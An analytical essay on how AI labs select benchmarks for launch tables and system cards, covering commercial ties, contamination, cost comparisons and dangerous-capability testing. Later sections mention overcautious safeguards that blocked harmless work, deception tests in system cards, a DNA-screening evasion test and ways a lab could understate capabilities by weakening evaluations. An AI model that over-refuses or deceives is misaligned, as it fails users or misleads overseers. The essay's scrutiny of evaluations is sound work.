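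A company that sells to several labs would risk losing the others if it favoured one. That protection is weaker at Scale AI now that Meta, one of its customers, owns nearly half of it. The results on SWE-bench Pro show no sign of favouritism, though. Anthropic's models had the top score from April to July 2026, and Scale AI later helped publish a repair that exposed the benchmark's faults.

Arena resembles a credit-rating agency, which earns fees from the companies whose bonds it rates. Arena needs labs' money and their new models, but it also needs the public to believe its rankings. The private testing that Singh and colleagues criticised shows how a service for labs can affect a public leaderboard even when nobody falsifies a vote. Arena could reassure readers by publishing who its paying customers are and how many private versions each has tested.

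### Customers and partners: FrontierCode and CursorBench

Companies that build products on AI models have good reason to measure them accurately, because choosing the wrong model costs them money. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released FrontierCode on 8 June 2026 to test whether the people who run a software project would accept a model's code. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks and spent over 40 hours on each, which adds up to more than 6,000 hours of skilled work.

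The maintainers divided their requirements into blockers, which would make them reject a change, and less serious quality issues. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other solution gets a weighted score. In one task, the model has to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, but the solution failed because a later change to the function would have affected only the first line. An experienced programmer would understand the reason for this rule, but the test still partly measures agreement with particular maintainers' tastes.

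Lu and colleagues also state that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer grading errors than other leading benchmarks. Elsewhere in the same post, they apply the 81% figure only to wrong solutions that pass, and they compare FrontierCode only with SWE-bench Pro. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't easily check which claim is right.

Opus 4.8 led Cognition's first FrontierCode results with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, against 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The next day, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and announced that it had the highest score of any frontier model. Someone must have tested Fable 5 before the benchmark was public. That is normal for a customer with early access and doesn't make the score wrong. But rival labs had no time to respond before the launch coverage.

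Cognition works with OpenAI too. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra quotes Silas Alberti, a senior Cognition researcher who co-wrote FrontierCode, praising the model and saying that Devin would offer it on launch day. It also quotes staff of ARC Prize and Epoch AI, whose tests appear in the launch table. None of this shows that anyone paid for praise, and Astra narrowly lost to Fable 5 on both FrontierCode rows. But an endorsement from a benchmark's maker is not independent of the benchmark result.

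Labs also quote tests that belong to a single customer. In the Fable 5 announcement, Anthropic cited a finance benchmark from the software company Hebbia and trading evaluations from the firm IMC. These tests may reflect real work better than any public benchmark. But a lab with dozens of early customers can quote only the best few results, and readers can't see the rest.

CursorBench shows how quickly a neutral test can stop being neutral. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) dates its unveiling to 11 March 2026 and describes how Cursor builds the tasks. A tracking tool links finished code to the requests Cursor's engineers originally made to an AI model, which gives Cursor a real request and a solution the engineers accepted. One task consists of an error report and the word "fix". Cursor says that tasks like these separate models better than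 public benchmarks do and better match developers' experience.

Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, an article about Cursor's testing of Fable 5, calls Cursor "an unusually neutral judge" because it supports every major lab's models alongside its own. But by 8 July, Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI, owned Cursor. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that day that SpaceXAI had trained Grok 4.5, its first model since the purchase, with Cursor and was promoting it for coding and office work.

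Cursor disclosed in a footnote to the launch that Grok 4.5 had an advantage on CursorBench because an earlier snapshot of Cursor's own code had accidentally entered the training data. Cursor said that the exact effect was unclear, that it had removed the data for future models and that it was preparing a larger update to the benchmark. It deserves credit for the disclosure, since nobody outside the company could have discovered the leak. Even so, the caption to the results chart on Cursor's product page listed CursorBench alongside three public tests.

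The snapshot probably contained the accepted solution to any task the engineers finished before it was taken. For tasks finished later, it would have contained only the surrounding code, which would help the model less. Cursor could estimate the effect by comparing Grok 4.5's lead over other models on the two groups of tasks.

Grok has another advantage that remains after the snapshot is removed. SpaceXAI and Cursor also trained the model on trillions of tokens (word fragments) from developers' sessions in Cursor, and CursorBench consists of such sessions. Developers who use Cursor will benefit from that training, so for them the higher score is partly deserved. The score is a poorer guide for someone who plans to use the model with other software.

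The change of owner could also make the test harder to run. IDC (2026), a market research firm, notes that Cursor's access to OpenAI's models could now, in principle, help SpaceXAI train a competitor, though nobody has accused Cursor of misusing that access. A lab worried about this may be less willing to give Cursor early access to its models.

### Which safeguards answer which worry

The case for letting insiders make benchmarks is strong. GDPval and FrontierCode each took thousands of hours of expert work, and only Cursor could have built a test from its own engineers' requests. Epoch AI approached several possible funders before agreeing terms with OpenAI. Readers who trusted only benchmarks without commercial ties would be left mostly with cheaper tests, which often have their own faults. But each safeguard deals with only part of the problem that commercial ties create.

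| Worry | Safeguard | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The lab trained on the answers | An outsider withholds the problems and solutions, and runs the test | A small withheld set reveals only large effects |
| The lab used the test to guide development | A limit on how often the lab can run it | The lab can build a similar test for itself |
| The test suits its maker's strengths | Published rules for choosing tasks, and rivals' scores at good settings | Skills that the rules exclude |
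| The sponsor is hidden | Disclosure to task writers before they start, and on the benchmark's page | The sponsor's influence on what the test covers |
| The tasks are faulty | An audit by outsiders who agree to keep the tasks secret | Faults that appear only as models improve |
| The maker sells to labs it ranks | A public list of customers, and the same testing terms for every lab | Pressure to keep customers happy |

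Disclosure is the easiest of these safeguards to adopt, but it doesn't tell readers how much to adjust a score. Withholding answers gives firmer evidence about cheating, but it doesn't help when a test's subject favours the lab that designed it, because the lab can benefit from that choice without cheating.

A benchmark's subject may favour the lab that made it, and the best protection is for rivals to use the test too. Anthropic promoted Claude Opus 5 with its score on GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis' version of OpenAI's benchmark. This suggests that the tasks don't favour OpenAI's models much, but it isn't proof, because Anthropic was leading on the test at the time. The evidence would be stronger if labs kept reporting their scores after falling behind.

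## Comparing the launch table with how the lab makes money

If labs report the benchmarks that matter to their customers, a lab that depends on business contracts should publish a different mix from one that depends on consumer subscriptions or advertising. Readers can check this by sorting the rows of each launch table by subject and comparing the result with what the lab sells.

### Counting the rows

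The count below covers three tables from autumn 2026. Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2 lists 14 benchmarks. The table in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra has 40 rows, and the one on Google DeepMind's product page for Gemini 4 has 17, with scores for two models called Carbon and Argon. Each row is classified by the task the model has to do, or by the lab's own heading if the task fits two types. "Other" covers general indexes, web search, mixed-subject exams, long documents, abstract puzzles and robotics.

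| Type of test | Fable 5.2 (14) | GPT-6 Astra (40) | Gemini 4 (17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2 (14%) | 6 (15%) | 3 (18%) |
| Office, finance and other professional work | 3 (21%) | 4 (10%) | 2 (12%) |
| Computer use | 1 (7%) | 3 (8%) | 2 (12%) |
| Science and health | 2 (14%) | 6 (15%) | 1 (6%) |
| Mathematics | 0 | 1 (3%) | 1 (6%) |
| Images and video | 1 (7%) | 1 (3%) | 2 (12%) |
| Cybersecurity | 2 (14%) | 5 (13%) | 3 (18%) |
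| Safe behaviour | 0 | 6 (15%) | 0 |
| Consumer use | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost or speed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 3 (21%) | 8 (20%) | 3 (18%) |
| First row | FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | Agents' Last Exam (computer use) | Artificial Analysis' index (general) |

The three labs' tables contain similar mixes of benchmarks. Coding makes up 14% to 18% of each table, and coding, professional work and computer use together make up 43% of Anthropic's rows, 33% of OpenAI's and 41% of Google's. The largest difference is OpenAI's six rows on safe behaviour. Without them, those three categories would make up 38% of its rows.

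The labs differ more in which tests they pick within a type than in which types they pick. AutomationBench (business tasks), OSWorld (computer use) and Terminal-Bench-Science appear in all three tables in some version. No coding benchmark is in all three, although coding is the skill all three labs sell most openly to developers.

Other people would sort some rows differently. Agents' Last Exam consists of long professional tasks, and moving it from computer use to professional work would raise the latter's share to 13% for OpenAI and 18% for Google. Terminal-Bench-Science runs at a command line, so it could count as coding, which would leave Google with no science row. OpenAI also gives FrontierCode two rows and the ARC-AGI puzzles three. In a table of 14 rows, each such decision changes a share by 7 points. Anyone who repeats the count should have a second person sort the rows separately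 and report how often the two agree.

Three tables are also far too few to establish that how a lab makes money determines which benchmarks it reports. They can show whether the idea fits the most prominent cases, and individual results from Meta, SpaceXAI and Moonshot add a little more evidence.

### Where the money comes from

Anthropic mostly sells to businesses. Reuters reported in October 2025 that business customers brought in about 80% of its revenue. At the time, about 70% of OpenAI's revenue came from people who paid for ChatGPT, according to the Financial Times. OpenAI has since begun showing advertisements to some ChatGPT users. Both percentages have probably changed in a year of fast growth, so they are only a rough guide to late 2026.

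Google and Meta can pay for AI with money from their other businesses. According to Alphabet's annual report for 2024, advertising brought in 76% of its revenue. The cloud division, which rents out computing and AI models, brought in 12%. Advertising made up 98% of Meta's revenue that year.

SpaceXAI sells subscriptions to its chatbot, Grok, and now owns the coding tool Cursor. Moonshot gives away the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so another company can host the model and keep the income. Moonshot still sells subscriptions and access to its own hosted copy, and the attention from a good launch may attract customers, staff and investors.

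The three labs' sales channels look more alike than their revenue does. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 through subscriptions, its own API, and the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google, and Microsoft. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra through subscriptions, its own API, Microsoft, and Amazon. Google offers Gemini 4 through subscriptions, an API, a business platform, its coding tool Antigravity, and the AI mode of its search engine.

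### Matches and mismatches

Anthropic's launch table matches how the company makes money more closely than the other labs' tables do. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, and its table opens with two coding tests and has three more rows on office work or freelance projects.

OpenAI's launch table is a poor match for how the company makes money, at least on the 2025 figures. Most of the company's revenue came from consumers, but none of the table's 40 rows measures how well the model explains a school subject, plans a holiday or gives personal advice. The one test of medical conversation, HealthBench Professional, covers clinicians' work. The computer-use tests come closest to measuring consumer use, because the announcement mentions filling in forms and organising a calendar, but it also mentions updating customer records, which is a business task.

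Google's and Meta's launch tables match their total income even less closely. Google's table has no row on search or advertising. Meta reported Muse Spark 1.3's scores on one test each of coding, computer use and business automation, a selection that would suit Anthropic. Meta also has a coding product to promote, Muse Code. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Muse Spark 1.3 running in Muse Code scored about the same as Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code.

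It is better to compare the launch table with the income that a new flagship model could add. Few advertisers will spend more with Google because Gemini improved at bug fixing, and most ChatGPT subscribers would probably keep paying without knowing any score. But a software company that buys millions of model calls may switch suppliers over a few benchmark points. On this view, launch tables resemble one another because the labs are competing for the same business customers, however each lab earns the rest of its income.

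MindStudio, a software vendor, reports that on an earnings call on 23 July 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, named coding and autonomous agents as top priorities for Gemini 4. His statement is better evidence of Google's priorities than the launch table, because Google had no Gemini 4 scores yet and couldn't know which tests the model would do well on.

Grok 4.5 also fits, since SpaceXAI promoted it for coding and office work. Moonshot is harder to place. If it wants to be noticed, a high rank on a general index would help it more than a benchmark result on invoices. But labs that sell access also want a high rank, so highlighting one would be consistent with either business.

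#### Law and finance

In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) predict that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from sectors where the strongest models are worth their high price. Their benchmark covers 11 of these sectors, including software engineering, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law and quantitative trading. The forecast comes from a firm that sells research, but it is independent of any lab's launch table.

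All three tables cover software engineering and cybersecurity, but none has a separate test of finance, law or trading. Anthropic's omission of a separate finance test is odd, because the company announces on its page that Fable 5.2 sets a new bar in "coding, finance, and the sciences" and lists financial analysis among the main uses.

The labs fill this gap with testimonials. OpenAI's announcement quotes the legal AI company Harvey and the trading firm Jane Street, and Google's page has praise from companies that make legal and financial software. The labs already had customers in law by November, when legal benchmarks appeared among the scores they reported. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) mentions a result on a legal benchmark with Harvey's name. The next day Google launched another model, Gemini 4 Neon, and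 claimed first place on Legal Research Bench and Tax Agent Bench, according to AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026).

Even a benchmark on the right subject may be a poor guide to how well a model does the work a customer needs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that rank highest on Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

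#### Mathematics and hacking

Few companies buy a model for its skill in research mathematics, and mathematics accounts for only two of the 71 rows, but it matters more to OpenAI than the row count suggests. OpenAI cites a 98% score on FrontierMath Tier 4 in the opening of the GPT-6 Astra announcement and later presents two new results about prime numbers. It may feature mathematics to advertise the model's general intelligence, to recruit researchers, or simply because it cares about the subject.

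Cybersecurity is the larger mismatch, because the labs report scores for skills that most customers can't use. In Anthropic's table, both cybersecurity rows and the protein design row give scores for Mythos 5.2, which only vetted users can get, but not for Fable 5.2 itself. Brandrums, a business blog, warned readers about the same practice in Anthropic's June table, where starred rows showed Mythos 5's results.

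OpenAI tested how well GPT-6 Astra could write software exploits without its usual safeguards. The version it sold at launch refused to write even a demonstration exploit, so these rows of the table are a poor guide to what an ordinary subscriber will get. A lab can still have reasons to publish such results. Vetted security teams are customers, governments may be watching, and the lab may feel obliged to disclose a dangerous ability.

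### Selection, strength or supply

A table full of coding tests could mean that a lab left out its model's weaker subjects, that the model is best at coding, or that the other subjects no longer have tests worth reporting. Outside measurements can help check whether the model is best at coding.

#### The "Claudiness" analysis

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for patterns of relative strength in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). He used principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising many correlated measurements with a few new ones. The analyst puts the scores in a grid, with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and rescales each column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 so that hard and easy tests count equally. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. The second is the weighted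 sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures most of the remaining differences.

With only two benchmarks, the result is simple. Let x be a model's rescaled coding score, y its rescaled mathematics score, and r the correlation between the two, which is positive because strong models tend to do well on both. The components are

- first: (x + y)/√2, which accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the variation
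- second: (x − y)/√2, which accounts for (1 − r)/2.

If r is 0.8, the first component accounts for 90% of the variation and the second for 10%. A model at +1.5 in coding and +0.5 in mathematics scores 1.41 on the first and 0.71 on the second. A model with those strengths swapped also scores 1.41 on the first, but −0.71 on the second. The two models are equally capable overall, but the first leans toward coding and the second toward mathematics.

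Burnham's first component worked like a measure of general capability. The second separated models that were relatively good at agent tasks but relatively weak at images and mathematics from models with the opposite profile. He named the second component "Claudiness" because Anthropic's models stood out on it.

The lean toward agent work showed up in a collection of scores that Anthropic had not picked for a launch, so a launch table that features agent work may accurately describe Claude models' relative strengths. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* found a similar lean when it compared coding and science scores.

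The method can't show where the lean came from. Anthropic may have trained its models for coding because its customers wanted that, in which case commercial strategy affected the models before anyone chose a benchmark. The components also depend on which tests are in the grid. Without image tests, for example, the second component couldn't have shown a weakness with images. Burnham himself asked whether the first component exists because skills carry over between tasks or because developers work on every benchmark at once.

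A later Epoch AI analysis, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, suggests that part of the lean persisted. It splits Epoch's capability index by subject. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall and 167 in software engineering. Each lab therefore emphasised a subject in which its model was strong.

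Anthropic has been catching up with competitors at understanding images. Fable 5.1 scored 44.8% on Chartography, which tests chart reading, and Fable 5.2 scored 73.4%, slightly above Gemini 4 Carbon's 72.5%.

#### Signs of selection

A model's real strengths don't fully explain what appears in its launch table. In September, OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra was "the best model for software engineering to date". Its table lists Astra's score of 67.0 on Artificial Analysis' coding index but leaves the cell for Fable 5.1 empty. Artificial Analysis published Fable 5.1's score of 70, the highest on the index, on the same day.

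The empty cell is easier to defend than the claim in the text. Fable 5.1 was two days old at the time, so OpenAI may not have had its score when it made the table. The row also already showed Astra behind two older Claude models, so showing it behind a third would have changed little.

By November OpenAI had changed its emphasis. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra led Terminal-Bench-Science and a test of building interactive 3D scenes, but its score on the coding index had not improved. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored 3 points lower than its predecessor on that index, mainly because it left more key facts out of its answers to questions about code. OpenAI called Astra the best model in the world for scientists. For coding, it promised economy and tidiness under the heading "Efficient workflows with cleaner code style".

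OpenAI's claims followed the subjects in which the model had improved. If it had chosen its emphasis by revenue alone, coding should have stayed near the top. Readers can't tell from the announcement whether OpenAI was describing the model honestly or promoting it selectively, because either would produce the same claims.

Google's omission of Humanity's Last Exam from its Gemini 4 table is more suspicious. Claw Times lists eight benchmarks that Google reported for Gemini 3.1 Pro in early 2026, and only Terminal-Bench, in a newer version, is also in the new table. Some of the others, such as GPQA Diamond at 94.3%, had little room for improvement. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 51.4% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, and Anthropic and OpenAI both still report that exam. OpenAI did so even though Astra scored 57.2%, behind three Claude models. Google may have dropped the exam because it has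 known errors, and Artificial Analysis had stopped using the full version by October. Even so, the omission makes it somewhat more likely that Gemini 4 did poorly on it.

#### The supply of tests

Saturation explains much of the decline of mathematics benchmarks in launch tables. OpenAI reported 100% on AIME 2025 for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the same score when it could run code, according to The Day After AI's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2*. None of the three autumn tables includes the exam. Mathematicians had written harder tests, but GPT-6 Astra then nearly completed one of them, FrontierMath Tier 4. RiemannBench, which is in Google's table, still leaves some room for improvement, with a top score of 76%.

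Coding tests also saturate, but new ones appear quickly. The three tables include SWE-sweep, FrontierSWE, DeepSWE and FrontierCode. A likely reason for the quick supply is that companies that sell coding tools or training data will pay to have tests made. The supply of usable tests therefore depends partly on the same market as the labs' income, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

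A shortage of harder tests can't fully explain the labs' choices, because labs don't consistently avoid saturated tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 95% or more in ten of OpenAI's 40 rows, and OpenAI presented the lack of room for improvement as an achievement. No score for Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 in Anthropic's table is that high, and Gemini 4 has only one that is.

Labs also leave out tests on which models still have plenty of room to improve. The Remote Labor Index measures how often a model completes real freelance projects to a professional standard. The best score was 2.5% when the index came out, and Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Fable 5. Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%. Of the three tables, only Anthropic's includes the index, and Anthropic leads on it by 20 points.

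Anthropic's table also gives GPT-6 Astra 20.8%, well above Fable 5.1's 17.9%, which weakens the impression that the lab picked a test it wins. If OpenAI had run the index before its September launch, it could have advertised a lead over Anthropic's newest model. The work of judging whole freelance projects is a more plausible reason for OpenAI to leave the index out than a wish to hide its score.

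### Whether benchmarks or products came first

Benchmarks that a lab picks to promote its products should appear in its launch tables once those products exist, while those it picks as goals should appear before then. Two years of Anthropic's releases include examples of both.

In October 2024 Anthropic launched an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a table that opened with GPQA Diamond and also included two mathematics tests and SWE-bench Verified. By November 2026 Anthropic had dropped GPQA Diamond and the mathematics tests from its launch table and put two coding tests first.

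**Coding** appeared in the tables before Anthropic had its own coding tool. CodingFleet, a blog that compares coding models, lists Claude's successive scores on SWE-bench Verified as 33.4%, 49.0%, 62.3% and upwards. The 49.0% score dates from October 2024, and Anthropic first released Claude Code in February 2025, alongside the model that scored 62.3%. But other companies were already buying access to Claude for their coding tools when Anthropic began reporting the benchmark.

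The October 2024 launch introduced a trial version of computer use, together with a score on the OSWorld benchmark.

Anthropic launched a version of Claude for financial firms in July 2025 and included a finance test in its launch table for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. The Fable 5.2 table has no finance test, although Anthropic still sells the model for financial analysis.

The other labs' releases don't settle the matter either. OpenAI published GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks, in September 2025. In December it launched GPT-5.2, which Fortune (2025) singled out for its performance on professional work. AI News reported that OpenAI reserved the model's advanced spreadsheet and presentation features for paying users. In this case the benchmark came about three months before the features.

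*Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report from Google's Gemini team, already claimed leading results in coding and stressed that the model could process three hours of video. In November 2025, Google released Antigravity alongside Gemini 3, and Fortune (2025) noted the company's emphasis on agents. The Gemini 4 table has no test that is plainly about video.

Google has instead tied its strength with images to office work. It made a benchmark of knowledge work with complex visual files, and Artificial Analysis helped launch it on 10 November 2026. Eight days later, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) put Neon at 56% on this test and Fable 5.2 at 57%, so Google had evidently not designed a test on which only its own model could come first.

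A gap of three or four months between a benchmark and a product is weak evidence about which led to the other. Products take months to build, so a lab that reports a benchmark score in September and releases a matching feature in December was probably working on both in the summer. Internal planning documents could show which decision came first.

### Price and speed are selections too

None of the three tables has a row for cost or speed. Labs present those in separate charts and in the text, where they have at least as much freedom to choose which figures to show.

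OpenAI shifted its pitch from speed to cost when it cut its price. GPT-6 Astra initially cost $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output, 2.5 times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. The September announcement stressed speed. In a simulation on OSWorld 2.0, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for its predecessor. In November OpenAI cut Astra's price by 20%. In Newsroom America's summary of that launch, five of the six benchmark results come with a claim about cost.

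OpenAI also had a good cost result to advertise in September. Artificial Analysis found that Astra matched Fable 5 on its coding index at less than half the cost per task. But on the general index, Astra's higher price outweighed its lower token use, so speed was the safer thing to advertise.

The cost of a task is the number of tokens a model processes multiplied by their price, with a lower price for input it has already stored. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam at 5% of the cost, and that it cost about one-sixth as much as Fable on Harvey's legal test. The models have the same list prices, $8 for input and $40 for output, and stored input is cheaper with Fable. Nearly all of the cost difference must therefore come from how many tokens each model used, which depends heavily on the effort setting. OpenAI also disclosed that the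 leaderboard results for Fable 5.2 leave out nine tasks on which a fallback model was used.

The cost advantage is probably real. Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's models occupied most of the cost frontier, meaning no other model matched their scores for less money. The rest of the frontier models were from Anthropic and Meta. But the ratio was one-twentieth on one test and one-sixth on another, so a lab can gain a lot by choosing which one to put first.

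Google's claims for Neon also depend on the comparison. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, offered frontier-level intelligence "at a lower cost". Several figures describe how much lower:

| Comparison | Neon's cost per task | Other model's cost per task | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index, highest effort, against Carbon at its standard price | $6.44 | $7.76 | 17% lower |
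| The same, against Carbon at its discounted price | $6.44 | about $3.88 | 66% higher |
| Coding index, against Claude Opus 5.5 | $6.86 | $12.61 | 46% lower |
| Coding index, against Claude Fable 5.2 | $6.86 | $15.47 | 56% lower |

The second row is calculated from Artificial Analysis' figures. Google was selling Carbon at half price until 30 November, so for the first 12 days Neon was more expensive than Carbon on that index. The standard price is still the better basis for planning a year's spending.

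The cost comparison also depends on the effort setting. Artificial Analysis found that Neon at its second-highest setting matched Carbon for less than half the cost at standard prices. Google did not advertise the largest saving that an outsider had found. Its own figure for that setting was a 32% saving, according to AiSeek, though it may have used different tasks or a different price for Carbon.

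The claim that Neon matches its rivals at about half the cost comes from the coding index, where Neon scored 59 and both Claude models scored 58. It is a comparison with Anthropic's models, which are expensive, and doesn't show that Neon is cheaper than GPT-6.2 at the same level of performance.

Fable 5.2 led the same evaluator's general index but cost $26.54 per task, about four times as much as Neon. Kan and colleagues called it "smart but expensive". Anthropic also announced a price cut with the model but left costs out of its launch table. On its product page, though, it tells customers to start with the Opus model for most everyday work.

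Whether the more expensive model is worth the extra money depends on how much a failure costs the customer. Suppose it costs $20.10 more per task, the gap between Fable 5.2 and Neon on that index, and completes three more tasks in every hundred. The customer then pays $2,010 for three extra successes, or $670 each. That could be a good price for a legal filing but far too much for a routine spreadsheet. Neither a table of scores nor a chart of prices shows the cost per extra success.

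## Reading the choice of safety tests in a system card

Labs usually want high scores, but not on every test in a system card. Dangerous-capability tests measure how much a model could help someone build a biological weapon, break into computers or automate AI research. A high score can oblige the lab to add safeguards that its customers dislike. Other safety tests measure behaviour, such as whether the model refuses harmful requests or lies to its user. A good result on these is good news for the lab, but release announcements seldom include either kind of test.

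### What a high score can cost

Anthropic has published one measure of how much safeguards reduce performance. The launch table for Claude Fable 5.1 also shows Mythos 5.1, the version with looser safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post by paddo (2026), points to a footnote in which Anthropic attributes a 5.1-point gap on Terminal-Bench to Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports a similar problem with the previous model's biology filters. Anthropic cut their blocks by about 85% in August because they stopped too much harmless work.

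A lab therefore has a reason to hope its model stays below the threshold, and it can lower the model's scores without misreporting anything. It can give the model poor tools or few attempts, or leave its refusals switched on so that it fails questions it could have answered. To reduce refusals, Anthropic ran several of its biology tests on a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, which lacks the usual training to refuse. This tends to raise the scores, contrary to the commercial incentive.

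A lab has the strongest incentive to play down a model's dangerous capabilities when the model is just below a threshold that would bring new costs. A lab that already has the safeguards in place loses little from a higher score. Dangerous capabilities can also help sell a model. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), the model found unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and an operating system during expert-led testing and built working exploits for them. OpenAI advertised the model's 100% score on ExploitBench, a hacking test, alongside its mathematics results in the first paragraph of its launch post. Security firms will pay for that skill, so OpenAI had less reason to play it down.

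### How a lab's framework picks the tests

Each of these labs has a safety framework, a policy that names the dangers the lab watches for and the level of ability at which stricter safeguards apply. The framework largely determines which dangerous-capability tests the lab runs. Anthropic's has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make a known weapon. It crosses the second, CB-2, if it could replace the few experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic uses virology tests to help decide whether a model has crossed CB-1. For CB-2, it uses tests such as an RNA design task that 57 human specialists have also attempted.

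OpenAI sorts its tests the same way. Its card for GPT-6.2 has separate headings for the tests behind the High and Critical biology ratings, and another for "additional informational assessments". The table compares the two labs' conclusions, with OpenAI's ratings as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

| Risk area | Anthropic: Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
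|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Treated as past CB-1, below CB-2 | High |
| Cybersecurity | Strongest Claude model so far | Critical |
| Automating AI research | Below the threshold | Astra High, Sol below High |
| Covert influence campaigns | Inconclusive | Not a tracked category |
| Misaligned behaviour | Risk rated low | Tested, but not a tracked category |

Anthropic reached the same conclusions on biology, AI research and misalignment for Mythos 5.2 in November. The two columns use different scales, so the third row doesn't show that Astra is the better AI researcher. The labs may have set their thresholds at different levels.

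The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers harmful manipulation and misalignment as well as weapons, hacking and AI research, so its scope is closer to Anthropic's. xAI's tests of Grok 4.1 for weapons knowledge and flattery date from November 2025. Both sources are over a year old, so they are a weaker guide to what those labs test now.

Outsiders can't easily repeat most of these tests. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations itself, though partners such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio wrote some of them. OpenAI also has its own tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model must predict the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics. The labs do test some of the same subjects. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) includes tests of virology troubleshooting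 and of predicting which altered virus shells will still work, and Anthropic's cards cover both.

A system card can present the same skills as a benefit in one chapter and a danger in another. In the summary of capabilities, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 leads on most of its life-science benchmarks, including protein design. In the weapons assessment, Anthropic stresses the model's weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement. These statements are compatible because the first compares the model mainly with other models and the second with the world's best specialists, but someone who read only one would get a lopsided impression.

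### A test that Anthropic plans to drop

DNA synthesis companies screen their orders for dangerous sequences. SecureBio's "DNA Synthesis Screening Evasion" test checks whether a model can design fragments that get past this screening and assemble into a virus. In its September card, Anthropic said it plans to drop the test. It doubts, as it had in earlier cards, that a design that passes the test would work biologically, and it adds that the automatic grader may reject some valid approaches.

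Anthropic used three kinds of automated test to assess CB-1:

| Test | Result Anthropic considers notable | Mythos 5.1's result |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology tasks (two) | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| DNA screening evasion | All 10 pathogens by at least one method | 1 of 10 |

Anthropic is dropping the only test on which the model scored below the threshold. A lab that wanted its model to look safe would have kept that test. The result would also change little, because Anthropic already applies the safeguards for models past CB-1. The measurement explanation is therefore much more convincing than the strategic one.

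Anthropic also changed how it runs the Virology Capabilities Test, to suit newer models. Claude Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on the old version but lost by 0.55 to 0.59 on the new one. Anthropic reasonably treats these differences as unimportant, since every score is far above the experts' average. But someone comparing Opus 5's scores in two cards without knowing about the change could conclude that the model had got worse.

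OpenAI's changes are harder to interpret. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section called "Coding Deception". In *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published a month later, the corresponding section is called "Blocker Deception". The headings alone don't show whether OpenAI replaced the test or renamed it. A one-line change log for tests would make this clear.

### Results that leave the question open

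A lab can report a high score on a safety test without drawing a conclusion from it. One of Anthropic's tests measures how well a model can plan and run a covert influence campaign. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appears saturated and the model's targets were simulated people.

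There is a reasonable argument for using an easy test, because failing it is good evidence that a model is weak. But passing it is poor evidence that the model is strong, so the test can only rule a danger out. To find out whether its models have crossed the threshold, Anthropic needs a harder test. Three weeks later, Anthropic again reported results from an influence-campaign test, this time for Claude Opus 5.5, whose helpful-only version did slightly worse than Mythos 5.1.

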